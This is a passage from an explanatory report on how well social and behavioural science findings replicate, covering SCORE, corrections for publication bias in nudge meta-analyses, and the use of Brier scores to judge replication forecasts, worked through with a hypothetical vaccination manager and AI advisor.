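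The replication in this example estimated the effect correctly but failed two of the four tests. Its result wasn't significant, because 1,000 patients are too few to detect an effect of 0.10 SD reliably. The original estimate of 0.35 also fell outside the replication's interval of about −0.02 to 0.22. The original's interval (0.07 to 0.63) was wide enough to include the replication's estimate.

Pooling gives the highest rate because it includes the original result in the evidence used to test it. In the example, the pooled estimate is 0.14 SD, which is still 40% too high. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated how often simple pooling gives a false positive with sample sizes typical of SCORE. When there was no effect, the original was significant by luck and the replication was fairly small, pooling still indicated an effect up to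 73% of the time.

Researchers who analysed the SCORE replications conclude that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to say whether the replication succeeded. They prefer to estimate the effect from both studies, correcting for the fact that the original was selected because it was significant. For the 225 SCORE claims they could analyse this way, the average r was 0.30 in the originals, 0.15 in the replications and 0.19 in the corrected combination. An effect estimate is more useful than any of the 13 success rates to a manager who has to order vaccine, because the manager needs to know how large the effect is.

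### Why some decline is expected

SCORE set out to replicate only positive results, so the effects would have shrunk somewhat even if every researcher had been honest and every journal had published every result. As with the small reminder trials, chance tends to inflate significant results, and replications don't have the same upward bias. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

To see how much of the selection was SCORE's own doing, the team collected every outcome from 200 of the papers, significant or not. Of 3,066 results, 90% were significant. Choosing only positive claims therefore excluded about one result in ten, and most of the filtering must have happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to print. (Some of the 90% will also reflect real effects in large samples.)

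The replications also had limited statistical power. If every original estimate had been exactly right, the average power reported by Tyner and colleagues implies that about 93% of papers would have replicated. Limited power therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the observed 49% and 100%.

It matters little to someone taking advice whether SCORE or the journals selected the positive results. A manager looking for an intervention that works will also select positive results, and so will an AI advisor searching for the manager. Both should expect a decline for the same reason.

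### Same data, same question, new data

SCORE also ran two checks that need no new participants. In a reproducibility check, someone repeats the original analysis on the original data. Authors had made data available for only 24% of the 600 papers examined. The team tested 143 papers and got approximately the same result for 74% of them, but precisely the same result for only 54%. *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (Gay, Miske and colleagues, 2026) defines an approximate match as an effect within 15% of the original or a p-value within 0.05 of the original. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the approximate match rate was 91% when authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

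Rerunning a study's analysis on its original data finds coding mistakes and missing records. It can't detect a result that arose by chance, because it uses the same sample, and it can't detect invented data. Anyone who reran the analysis on the fabricated insurance forms would get the published result.

In a robustness check, other people choose how to analyse the original data. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently examined one claim from each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, found no clear effect in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the estimates within 0.05 SD of the published one.

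Even that standard would be loose for reminders. The average reminder in the vaccination megastudies raised uptake by less than 0.05 SD, so two analysts could differ by more than the whole effect and still count as agreeing. Robustness checks show how much a result depends on one analyst's choices, but neither they nor reproducibility checks show how much it depends on chance in the sample. Only replication draws a new sample. It can still repeat a flaw in the design, so a reminder trial that counts only vaccinations at its own clinics might replicate perfectly and overstate the health benefit every time.

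### From a p-value to a chance of replication

Most published claims will never be tested by a replication. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), Vu and Faridani use a claim's p-value to estimate how a replication would probably turn out. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. They consider a replication with the same sample size as the original and count it as successful if its result is statistically significant in the same direction.

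If an economics experiment has a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true effect is as large as the estimate, a replication has a 50% chance of reaching significance. But small true effects are common in this literature, so an estimate that only just reaches significance is more likely to overstate the true effect than to understate it. Vu and Faridani allow for this and put the chance at 25%. It rises to 40% at a p-value of 0.01 and reaches 80% only when the p-value is below 0.00006.

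A result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 22% chance of replicating in psychology, 10% in a set of social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, and 34% in randomised trials from a large collection of economics papers. The imagined reminder trial that found an effect of 0.35 SD would have a p-value of about 0.013, which in psychology implies roughly a one-in-three chance of replicating at the same size.

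These estimates predicted the outcomes of real replications well, once Vu and Faridani allowed for the larger samples that replicators used. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) uses another statistical method and also estimates that most original results have a low chance of reaching significance in an exact replication. It finds that a replication is least likely to produce a larger effect than the original when the original only just reached significance.

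If journals select results by their p-values, publication bias changes how many results with a given p-value, such as 0.04, are published, but not how likely each one is to replicate. An AI advisor could therefore make a reasonable estimate of a result's chance of replicating from the p-value in an abstract, without knowing how many null results went unpublished. Estimating the spread of true effects in a field still requires a correction for the missing studies.

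The same work shows that one failed replication can be weak evidence against an effect. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has about a 16% chance of reflecting a true effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size cuts that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because replications of small real effects usually fail too. An advisor that treats "failed to replicate" as "does not work" would overreact in such a case. A failure in a much larger sample, as in many of SCORE's replications, is stronger evidence.

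### The health behaviour replications

The flu manager would learn more from replications of health research. The Center for Open Science (2025), the non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, has started the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, with 60 or more replications planned. The claims come from papers published from 2015 to 2024 in six journals, including *American Journal of Health Promotion* and *Annals of Behavioral Medicine*, so many of the papers are newer than any in SCORE.

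The first results came out in August 2026, when the organisers used them to score a forecasting competition. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 46% of 41 claims had replicated. With so few claims, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could easily match SCORE's or be well below it. The organisers have not yet reported how much the effects shrank, which is the figure an advisor needs most.

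The Center for Open Science plans to publish all the outcomes of its *Replicability Project* in December 2026, after a 1 December deadline for replicators, according to the project's page. The outcomes may be less informative about interventions than the project's name suggests, because the latest round accepts only replications that use existing data, such as health surveys. Such data are better suited to testing claims about which people exercise or smoke than claims about the effect of a reminder, which researchers usually have to test by sending reminders.

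### Whether the replications apply to interventions today

One objection to this evidence is that replications differ from the original studies. Tyner and colleagues accept that no replication is exact, and give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the wrong choice could make a sound finding look false.

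SCORE found statistically significant results in the opposite direction from the original in 10% of papers. If an effect is truly zero, chance alone produces such a result only 2.5% of the time, and less often if the effect is real. Some of these reversals therefore probably reflect differences in people, methods or circumstances, as one would expect if effects depend on the setting.

This is a better defence of the original researchers than of anyone who relies on their results. The manager's clinics also differ from the original study's setting, and nobody will check the manager's version of the reminder against the original materials. If an effect shrinks by half when a careful team repeats the study, a manager has little reason to expect the full effect.

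Another objection is that research has improved since 2018, and good evidence supports this. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) examined 240,355 psychology articles and found that barely significant results had become less common in every branch of the field. Samples have also grown. In social psychology, the median rose from 80–100 participants to about 250, as Bogdan reports in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*.

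Larger samples reduce the exaggeration in published effects, but much less for small effects than for large ones. Suppose a reminder has a true effect of 0.10 SD. Studies that split 90 people into two groups and find a significant positive result will estimate the effect at about 0.51 SD on average. With 250 people, the average is still about 0.31 SD, three times the true effect. Samples that are adequate for many laboratory effects are still far too small for most nudges.

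Data sharing has also improved, at least at one leading journal. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe checks on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. The final dataset was fully available for about three quarters of the articles. In all, 58% of articles were fully reproducible from the final dataset, but only 28% were from the raw data. These figures do not measure whether the findings would hold up in new samples.

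Effects reported in newer studies probably need a smaller discount than older ones, but nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller. The study that seemed to provide one has been retracted. In it, four laboratories adopted large samples, advance registration and open materials, and reported that replications of 16 new discoveries produced effects 97% as large as the originals. The Center for Open Science welcomed this as a sign that the reforms were working, and later added a notice of the retraction.

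A harder objection to answer is that many of SCORE's claims have nothing to do with interventions. The programme accepted any quantitative claim about people or their organisations, including plain associations, and Tyner and colleagues don't report separate results for interventions. The typical effect that remained after replication, 0.20 SD, is also about five times that of the vaccine reminders, so SCORE was mostly studying other kinds of effect. DellaVigna and Linos corrected nudge trials published in journals for selective publication and found that a similar share of the effect remained, about 37%. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though their correction was very uncertain.

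### Why one discount does not fit every finding

An AI advisor that multiplied every published effect by 0.4 would underestimate some of them. It would reduce the increase from the Walmart reminders from 2.0 percentage points to 0.8, even though the published figure was hardly exaggerated. The Walmart trial was huge, its organisers reported every arm, and later reminders at CVS had about the same effect in standard deviations.

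For a small trial with a p-value of 0.04, however, 0.4 may be too high. The average combines claims that mostly hold up with claims that have no real effect behind them. For each of 211 pairs of studies, Van Aert and colleagues estimated the probability that the true r was zero, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The average probabilities were 28% for zero, 32% for 0.1, 26% for 0.3 and 15% for 0.5. Cutting every estimate by the same share would leave the estimates for false findings too high and those for sound findings too low, even if the average was right.

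The type of study also matters. In the SCORE papers that replicators tested by collecting new data, the median effect fell from 0.58 SD to 0.22. In those they tested with existing data, it fell only from 0.26 to 0.20. The two groups replicated at about the same rate, 48% and 51%, so a discount based on success rates would have missed the difference in shrinkage. Trials of reminders and defaults probably resemble the first group more, since testing such interventions usually requires new data.

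SCORE's data don't yet support a separate discount for each discipline. Tyner and colleagues report medians for papers, with education losing 27% of its effect and political science losing 69%. Van Aert and colleagues report averages for claims, with education losing 44% and political science only 36%. This ranking is a poor basis for advice because it reverses with the type of average used, and education had only 13 papers.

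A better discount would need pairs of original and replication estimates for interventions specifically. Each pair should record the sample sizes and standard errors, the kind of intervention, the starting rate, whether the outcome was an answer or an action, and whether the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. With enough pairs, an analyst could estimate how much of an effect usually remains on replication for, say, a text reminder tested on 200 people in one clinic.

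FORRT, a network that promotes open research, runs a searchable atlas, *Has this study been replicated?*, which links more than 4,700 original findings to attempts to repeat them. An advisor could look up a study there before recommending it. FORRT warns that the coverage is incomplete, and researchers don't choose what to replicate at random. They may prefer famous or doubtful findings, in which case a discount on published effects calculated from the whole collection would be too large for an ordinary trial of reminders. The atlas also labels attempts as successes or failures, so an analyst would have to get many of the effect sizes from the papers.

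## What do meta-analyses show once publication bias is corrected?

A manager who distrusts single studies can turn to a meta-analysis, which averages many of them. The best-known one on nudges is *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which covers more than 200 studies and about 2.1 million participants. It first reported an average effect of 0.45 SD. *How effective is nudging? #3* (erikgahner.dk) describes how the researchers later revised 50 effect sizes and dropped a few from a retracted study, which lowered the average to 0.43 SD. In the flu manager's clinics, an effect of that size would raise vaccination by 21 percentage points, or 21,000 extra vaccinations.

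In July 2022 the same journal published three critical letters. Two corrected the average for publication bias and got results close to zero. People were still arguing about the right figure in September 2026.

### What went into the average

Mertens and colleagues sorted nudges into three categories. Information nudges include letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Structure nudges change how options are arranged, for example by making one the default. Assistance nudges, such as reminders, help people do what they already intend. All three categories had positive average effects, and structure had the largest.

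The first version of the paper estimated that the effect of a new nudge could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.48 to 1.39 SD, and that about 15% of nudges backfire. It also tested for publication bias and found that small studies tended to report larger effects. The average effect fell to 0.31 SD assuming moderate bias, and assuming severe bias it fell to 0.03 in the first version and 0.08 in the corrected data. Mertens and colleagues thought the evidence only partly supported the severe case, and kept the uncorrected average in the abstract.

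The statistician Beth Tipton objects to that choice in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. She points out that nobody would report the unadjusted estimate in the abstract of an observational study when an adjusted one was available. The choice also matters for AI advisors because many of them read little beyond the abstract.

### How a selection model works

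The first kind of correction, a selection model, uses the pattern of published results to estimate how many are missing. In the earlier example of 1,000 small reminder trials, the true effect was 0.10 SD, but the published trials averaged 0.22 SD.

An analyst who sees only the published trials can still detect publication bias, because the number of estimates drops abruptly below 0.28 SD, the threshold for significance. Chance wouldn't cause this drop, since a trial is about as likely to find 0.27 as 0.29. If ten times as many estimates lie just above the threshold as just below it, journals have probably published about one in ten of the results below it. The analyst can therefore count each published non-significant trial ten times, which brings the average back to 0.10.

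A selection model does this in one calculation. It treats the probability of seeing a published estimate y as

f(y) = w(p) × N(y; μ, s² + τ²) / A

Here N is the normal, bell-shaped curve, μ is the average true effect, τ is the spread of true effects between studies, and s is the study's standard error. The weight w(p) is the relative chance that a result with p-value p is published, and A makes the probabilities add up to one. The analyst looks for the values of μ, τ and w that best fit the published results.

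The calculation depends on strong assumptions. As Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, selection models assume that publication depends only on the p-value, and that the chance of publication is constant within each band of p-values. Journals that also favour large effects would break the first assumption. The calculation also assumes that true effects follow a normal curve, with as many far below the average as far above it. This hardly matters if all the studies test nearly the same thing, but matters a great deal for nudges.

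### What RoBMA adds

The second kind of correction uses the relationship between effects and their standard errors. If small studies get published only when they find large effects, published effects will rise with the standard error. An analyst can draw a line through the estimates and extend it to a standard error of zero to estimate what an infinitely large study would find. Suppose trials with a standard error of 0.20 average 0.41 SD, while trials with a standard error of 0.02 average 0.05 SD. The corrected effect is then 0.01 SD. This method is called PET, and a related one, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error.

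In the nudge data, the line relating effect size to standard error had a slope of 2.10. A trial the size of the small reminder trials would therefore report an effect about 0.29 SD larger than a very large trial would. If nudges had no effect and journals published only significant positive results, the slope would be about 2.3.

PET and PEESE can misclassify a real difference between small and large studies as publication bias. Researchers may run small studies of interventions that they expect to work well, or deliver an intervention more intensively when there are only 50 participants. Small studies would then have larger effects even if journals published every result.

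Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, uses both corrections instead of choosing between them. It combines models with and without an average effect, with and without variation between studies, and with nine options for publication bias (none, six selection models, PET and PEESE), which gives 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 models. At the start, the probability is 50% that there is an average effect, 50% that effects vary between studies, and 50% that there is publication bias. RoBMA then gives more weight to models that predicted the published data well and averages the estimates from all 36. For example, if two models start with equal weight and one predicts the data four times as well, its weight becomes 80% and the other's becomes 20%. If the better model's estimate is zero and the other's is 0.20 SD, the average is 0.04 SD.

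### Near zero by several routes

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) applied RoBMA to the nudge data. Because the method couldn't properly handle several results from one study, they ran it twice. One run treated all the results as independent, and the other kept only the most precise result from each study. The table shows some of their estimates in standard deviations.

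| Nudges | Uncorrected | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An advisor that quotes the 0.04 is averaging two possibilities, no effect and an effect of about 0.08 SD, that the data can't distinguish. RoBMA reports a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For all nudges, the Bayes factor for a zero average was 0.95, so the data hardly favoured either hypothesis, and the probability of a non-zero average stayed near 51%. The models with no effect contribute exactly zero to the 0.04, so the others must average about 0.08 SD.

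In the second run, the data favoured a non-zero average effect by about three to one, which Maier and colleagues call weak evidence. Their title reflects only the first run. The corrected estimate for food nudges is also unstable, at 0.02 or 0.27 depending on which results are included.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. A selection model gave an average effect of −0.01 SD. Averaging only the adequately powered studies gave 0.07, and "trim and fill", which adds estimates for studies that seem to be missing, gave 0.08. Their main point was that effects vary enormously for reasons nobody has identified, not that nudges fail, and they named defaults as an exception to their low expectations.

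Larger collections show a similar drop. Kaiser and colleagues, in a 2025 paper whose abstract appears in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2025), combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other interventions in health, finance and sustainability. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with a spread of 0.129 between effects. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 nudge meta-analyses with an average effect of 0.27 SD. The average was 0.29 after Bayesian averaging across models of publication bias, but only 0.004 after a correction for small-study effects. The same evidence can therefore support a modest effect or practically none, depending on the correction.

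### Testing the corrections against replications

One way to choose a correction is to test it where the answer is known. Kvarven and colleagues did this in 2020 with 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication across many laboratories. The laboratories had registered their plans in advance, and the results were going to be published regardless of the outcome. The meta-analyses' averages were almost three times as large as the replications', and the corrections tested didn't help much.

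Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2023) report in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* that RoBMA came closest to the replications in the same comparison and also beat other methods across 1,640 simulated conditions. However, its developers ran these tests themselves, and the comparison with replications used only 15 pairs. Some critics think that part of the gap between meta-analyses and replications reflects real differences between the studies, in which case a method that closes the whole gap corrects too much.

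RoBMA's estimates can be too low or too high. Bartoš and colleagues warn that they can be too low where researchers often adjust their analysis until the result is significant, because none of RoBMA's models directly allows for this. They also tried an earlier version on nine experiments that claimed to show people sensing the future, and it favoured the effect by about 98 to 1. Adding four selection models in which journals prefer positive results cut this to about 2 to 1, but the corrected average was still 0.10 SD, for an effect that almost certainly doesn't exist. The result depended heavily on which kinds of bias were included.

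Correcting a meta-analysis for publication bias usually leaves the question open instead of showing that there is no effect. In a reanalysis of 406 psychology meta-analyses, Bartoš and colleagues found that the share with strong evidence for an effect fell from 55.7% to 24.9%, while the share with strong evidence against an effect rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. An AI advisor that turns "no evidence for nudging" into "nudging doesn't work" therefore makes a serious mistake.

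### Pasta portions and bedtime reminders

Even a perfect correction for publication bias might produce a useless average. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #1*, on their blog Data Colada, that the nudge studies are too different to average. For both reminders and food nudges, they looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects.

The largest food effect, 3.08 SD, came from a cafeteria where some customers were served a 50% larger portion of pasta and ate more. The smallest, −0.24 SD, came from an online experiment in which fewer people chose vegetarian dishes when the menu listed them in a separate section. The researchers had expected this, so the effect could just as well have been coded as positive. The average of the two effects, 1.42 SD, is no help to a restaurant deciding what to do with its menu.

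Among reminders, the smallest effect came from labelling a vegetarian option "dish of the day" in Denmark. Four of 37 students chose it, compared with seven of 47 without the label, so two more takers would have made the effect positive. The students weren't randomly assigned. The largest effect came from a trial of bedtime texts to teenagers. The texts had no clear effect on the 46 participants as a whole, but the 20 white students slept longer, by 1.18 SD. The meta-analysis included only those 20. The trial's paper had reported the overall null result, so the meta-analysis introduced the selection.

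Simmons and colleagues doubt the corrected averages too. RoBMA estimated that finance nudges have zero effect, with no variation between them. If that were right, a default that enrols people in one kind of car insurance would have no more effect than a reminder that they had signed an honour code. Simmons and colleagues also suggest that publication bias can work in reverse, because researchers may not bother to study defaults whose large effects everybody expects.

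In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that the nudges differ greatly but said they had to use the same set as the paper they were criticising. With hindsight, they would have called their letter "No Overall Evidence". They still defend the average because it helps correct estimates from uncertain studies. Most people would sensibly prefer a restaurant with 4.7 stars from 200 ratings to one with five stars from two ratings, which is probably not as good as its score. Similarly, they would move the bedtime estimate towards the average for its category, cutting it from 1.18 to 0.07 SD.

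The restaurant comparison works for bedtime texts because a sample of 20 teenagers provides so little information, but a trial as large as Walmart's needs almost no such adjustment. The comparison also assumes that the category is sensible. Simmons and colleagues illustrate the problem of a poorly chosen category with three structures that are two storeys, two metres and two Taylor Swifts high. Their average height is two, with no variation, but that average is meaningless because the units differ.

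Expressing effects in standard deviations, which is meant to put every outcome on one scale, only partly prevents this. Many cafeteria customers finished their pasta, so the amounts eaten within each portion size were nearly identical. Dividing by that small spread produced the effect of 3.08. When the outcome was calories in the whole meal, the same change in portion size had an effect of about 0.80.

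The psychologist David Yeager, in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, more usefully divides nudges by whether they act on one decision or many. Nudges that act on a single decision, such as a default, often have effects of around 1 SD. Those that have to influence many decisions over weeks or months have much smaller effects. Letters comparing energy use reach about 0.02 SD at best, and even the best exercises for planning gym visits or study reach only 0.10 to 0.15 SD. An average near 0.4 SD would describe neither group.

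Gelman's own, simpler objection in that post is that most of the papers come from a literature that favours statistically significant results. The original data included 12 papers by two researchers whose work he doesn't trust, but he thinks removing them would hardly help because the other 200 or so would still have this problem.

### The case for looking only at positive results

In September 2026 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reopened the dispute in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*. He notes that 91% of the published estimates are positive. RoBMA and the selection model both give a corrected average close to zero, and both assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. They also estimate a wide spread, about 0.3 SD for RoBMA and 0.5 for the selection model. Together, these results imply that nearly half of all nudges backfire. Hardly any such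 findings appear in the literature, so if the models are right, researchers must have obtained them and left them unpublished.

Schimmack points out that the published results would also fit a lopsided spread, in which most nudges have small positive effects, a few have large ones, and hardly any do harm. Few negative results would then be missing, and the average would be well above zero. We can't tell from the published estimates alone which account is right, so the near-zero average depends partly on the assumption of symmetry.

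This criticism is sound. With an average of 0.04 SD and the spread of 0.32 that Bayesian Spectacles reports, about 45% of nudges would have harmful effects. Yet in the large trials that published every arm, all 22 Walmart messages and all eight CVS messages raised vaccination. The messages resembled one another, so they are far from 30 independent tests, but if nearly half of nudges backfired, some of these should have too.

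There is also evidence against the view that few results are missing. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) plots the effects for each domain and shows that in four of six domains they stop abruptly at or just below zero. A lopsided spread of true effects wouldn't cause such a sharp cutoff, because random error would blur it. For example, if a nudge has a true effect of 0.05 SD, more than a third of trials with a standard error of 0.14 will get a negative estimate. If most nudges have small positive effects and many studies are small, more than 9% of the estimates should be negative. The most likely explanation is that few nudges do real harm but some negative results are missing.

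Schimmack then proposes to set the negative effects aside and ask how large the positive ones are. From the fitted curves, he calculates that the nudges with positive true effects average 0.26 SD according to RoBMA and 0.44 SD according to the selection model. These averages have to be positive because they leave out every negative effect. The positive half of any normal curve centred on zero averages 0.8 times the spread, so if nudges were as likely to harm as to help, with a spread of 0.3 SD, the helpful ones would still average 0.24 SD. The manager can't use such an average to choose a reminder, because nobody knows beforehand whether that reminder's effect will be positive or negative.

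Schimmack's other estimate is harder to dismiss. It uses z-curve, a method he helped develop, which divides each estimate by its standard error and then estimates what mixture of true effects would produce the significant results. It doesn't assume a normal curve of effects. The average effect it gives is 0.37 SD for nudges with positive published results, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60, and 0.60 SD for those with significant positive results. Schimmack also estimates that 72% of the significant results would be significant again in an exact repeat, though he expects fewer in practice.

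A manager chooses among nudges that somebody has reported to work, so the average effect of those nudges is closer to what the manager needs than an average that includes every failure. The two sides disagree less about this average than their headlines suggest. By RoBMA's numbers, nudges that got a positive result in a trial with a standard error of 0.14 would have a true effect of about 0.25 SD on average, well within Schimmack's range.

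But 0.37 SD is about eight times the effect of the vaccine reminders in the large trials. The figure still combines defaults and pasta portions with text messages, which Schimmack warns against. It also depends on how many weak positive results went unpublished. Among the published positive results, 66% were significant. Z-curve estimates that the share among all the positive results researchers obtained was 46%, but it could be anywhere from 17% to 73%. At 17%, most of the non-significant results would have gone unpublished. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show that selection for significance was weak.

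### Climate interventions and the choice of model

*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much a result can depend on one model. It reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of ways to get people to save energy or water, recycle or drive less without paying them. It used a newer version of RoBMA that can handle several results from one study. The average effect was −0.093 SD before correction and 0.000 after, where a negative number means less harm to the climate. The Bayes factor favoured an average of zero by 63.5 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 98.4%.

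This is much stronger than "no evidence", but nearly all of it comes from PET, a way of modelling bias that predicted the data so well that the method gave it almost all the weight. When Hardaker and colleagues removed PET and PEESE and kept the selection models, the average was −0.064 and the data no longer favoured either side. For recycling, the estimate changed from −0.020 to −0.439. The conclusion therefore depends on whether small studies report larger effects because of bias or because they tested stronger interventions.

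The largest studies avoid much of that problem. The 17 estimates with more than 500 people in each group had an average of −0.028 SD before correction and −0.021 after, and the Bayes factor was close to 1. A trial would need about 40,100 people to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably, and only eight of the 17 had that many. An effect this small may still be worth having. Mertens and colleagues cite a trial in which letters comparing energy use cut consumption by 2% in more than 600,000 households, and Yeager puts the effect of such letters at about 0.02 SD. An AI advisor that treated this effect as zero could dissuade an energy company from sending letters that would reduce consumption.

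The version of the paper an advisor retrieves also matters. The 2025 preprint, *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions to mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and Bartoš), calls the earlier average benefit "an artefact of publication bias". The published version says only that this benefit may largely reflect publication bias and other small-study effects.

### Three answers for the flu manager

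Suppose the manager asks an AI advisor what to expect from text reminders, and the advisor converts one of the disputed averages into a number of patients. With 100,000 patients and a starting rate of 40%, the forecasts would be as follows.

| Average quoted | Extra vaccinations |
|---|---|
| 0.43 SD (Mertens and colleagues) | 21,000 |
| 0.04 SD (Maier and colleagues) | 2,000 |
| 0.37 SD (Schimmack, positive results) | 18,000 |

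The first forecast uses the published results without correction. If reminders have the same effect as they did in the large vaccination trials, the manager who relies on it would be left with about 19,000 unused doses. The third forecast corrects for selection, but it covers all nudges with positive results, and relying on it would waste nearly as many doses.

The second is about right, since the reminders in those trials raised vaccination by 0.04 to 0.05 SD. But this is luck, because Maier and colleagues' estimate for assistance nudges, the category that includes reminders, was 0.01 SD, which would give only 500 extra vaccinations. If the manager asked instead about booking every patient an appointment by default, 0.04 might be far too low, and the advisor could steer the health service away from its best option. An advisor that repeated the letter's title and left out the number might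 persuade the manager to drop the reminders.

The interval from 0.38 to 0.48 SD around the uncorrected average shows how precisely researchers have estimated that average. The effect of one new nudge could fall almost anywhere between some harm and a great deal of good, so the interval doesn't help predict it.

### Evidence that could settle it

Reanalysing the same 447 estimates is unlikely to help, because the two sides disagree about results that are missing from them. The best evidence would come from complete sets of trials, such as every nudge trial preregistered over several years, including the unpublished ones. If close to half of the large trials found that the nudge backfired, the symmetric models would be right. If nearly all found effects at or slightly above zero and a few found large ones, Schimmack would be right about the shape of the distribution. The nudge units' records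 already allow such a count for letters and emails, but they leave out defaults.

Researchers could also pick significant positive results at random from the nudge data and try to replicate them with large samples. Z-curve predicts that the true effects would average 0.60 SD. The normal curve fitted by RoBMA implies an average of about 0.30 to 0.45 SD, depending on how large the original studies were. A hundred good replications could probably distinguish between these predictions and would also show whether the 72% replication rate was realistic.

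The manager could not learn from either project what a reminder does. Researchers would need separate averages for similar interventions to work that out, and Bayesian Spectacles and Schimmack both call for more specific analyses. Progress has been slow, and Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that nobody can yet reliably predict where a given nudge will help, do nothing or backfire.

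Even a meta-analysis on a narrow topic requires judgment about which studies to include. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* covers only attempts to get people to eat less meat and other animal products, and its corrected average effect was 0.01 SD. When the researchers added 22 studies that fell just short of their quality standards, the pooled average was 0.20 SD.

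## Can AI tell which findings are weak?

The result of even a careful meta-analysis can depend on which studies it includes, so an advisor needs to be able to tell which ones are weak. It needs the same skill to warn the flu manager about one doubtful trial. Researchers usually test this skill by asking a forecaster how likely each published claim is to replicate, then comparing the forecasts with the replication results.

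### How the Brier score works

Most of these tests use the Brier score. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome counts as 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a claim an 80% chance of replicating scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing can say 50% every time and score 0.25.

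Forecasters have no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. If a claim has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecast of 70% gets an average score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25, and a forecast of 100% gets 0.30.

The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the claims. If a share b of them replicate, uncertainty equals b(1 − b), which peaks at 0.25 when half replicate. Resolution is higher when claims the forecaster rates as likely to replicate succeed much more often than claims rated unlikely. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the replication rate of the claims given that probability.

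Suppose researchers retest ten published claims about reminders, and five replicate. Three forecasters each sort the ten into five promising claims and five doubtful ones, and give every claim within a group the same chance of replicating.

| Stated chances | Promising claims that replicate | Doubtful claims that replicate | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
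| 80% and 20% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 95% and 5% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The claims that the forecaster in the bottom row rates as promising replicate more often than the rest, but the forecaster still does much worse than someone who says 50% every time. With enough past outcomes, a user could correct these forecasts by reading 95% as 60%, but this relabelling cannot improve their resolution. A forecaster who gives every claim here a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a manager choose between two interventions.

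### What people and machines managed in SCORE

SCORE, the programme in which about half of the papers replicated, also collected forecasts from people and machines. In one project, Replication Markets, participants traded contracts on replication outcomes, and the final prices served as probabilities. In another, repliCATS, groups discussed each claim before the organisers combined their estimates.

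The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, each by its best-performing measure. Choosing the best of several measures inflates both figures. The first version of the underlying preprint, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, reports median accuracy of 68% for repliCATS and 73% for Replication Markets. Those figures come from only 37 replications, so each has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three quarters of the time on a larger set of 132.

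People without special training can also identify some weak findings. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 prominent findings would replicate and were right 59% of the time. Telling them how strong the original evidence was raised this to 67%. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (2025) found no clear difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants.

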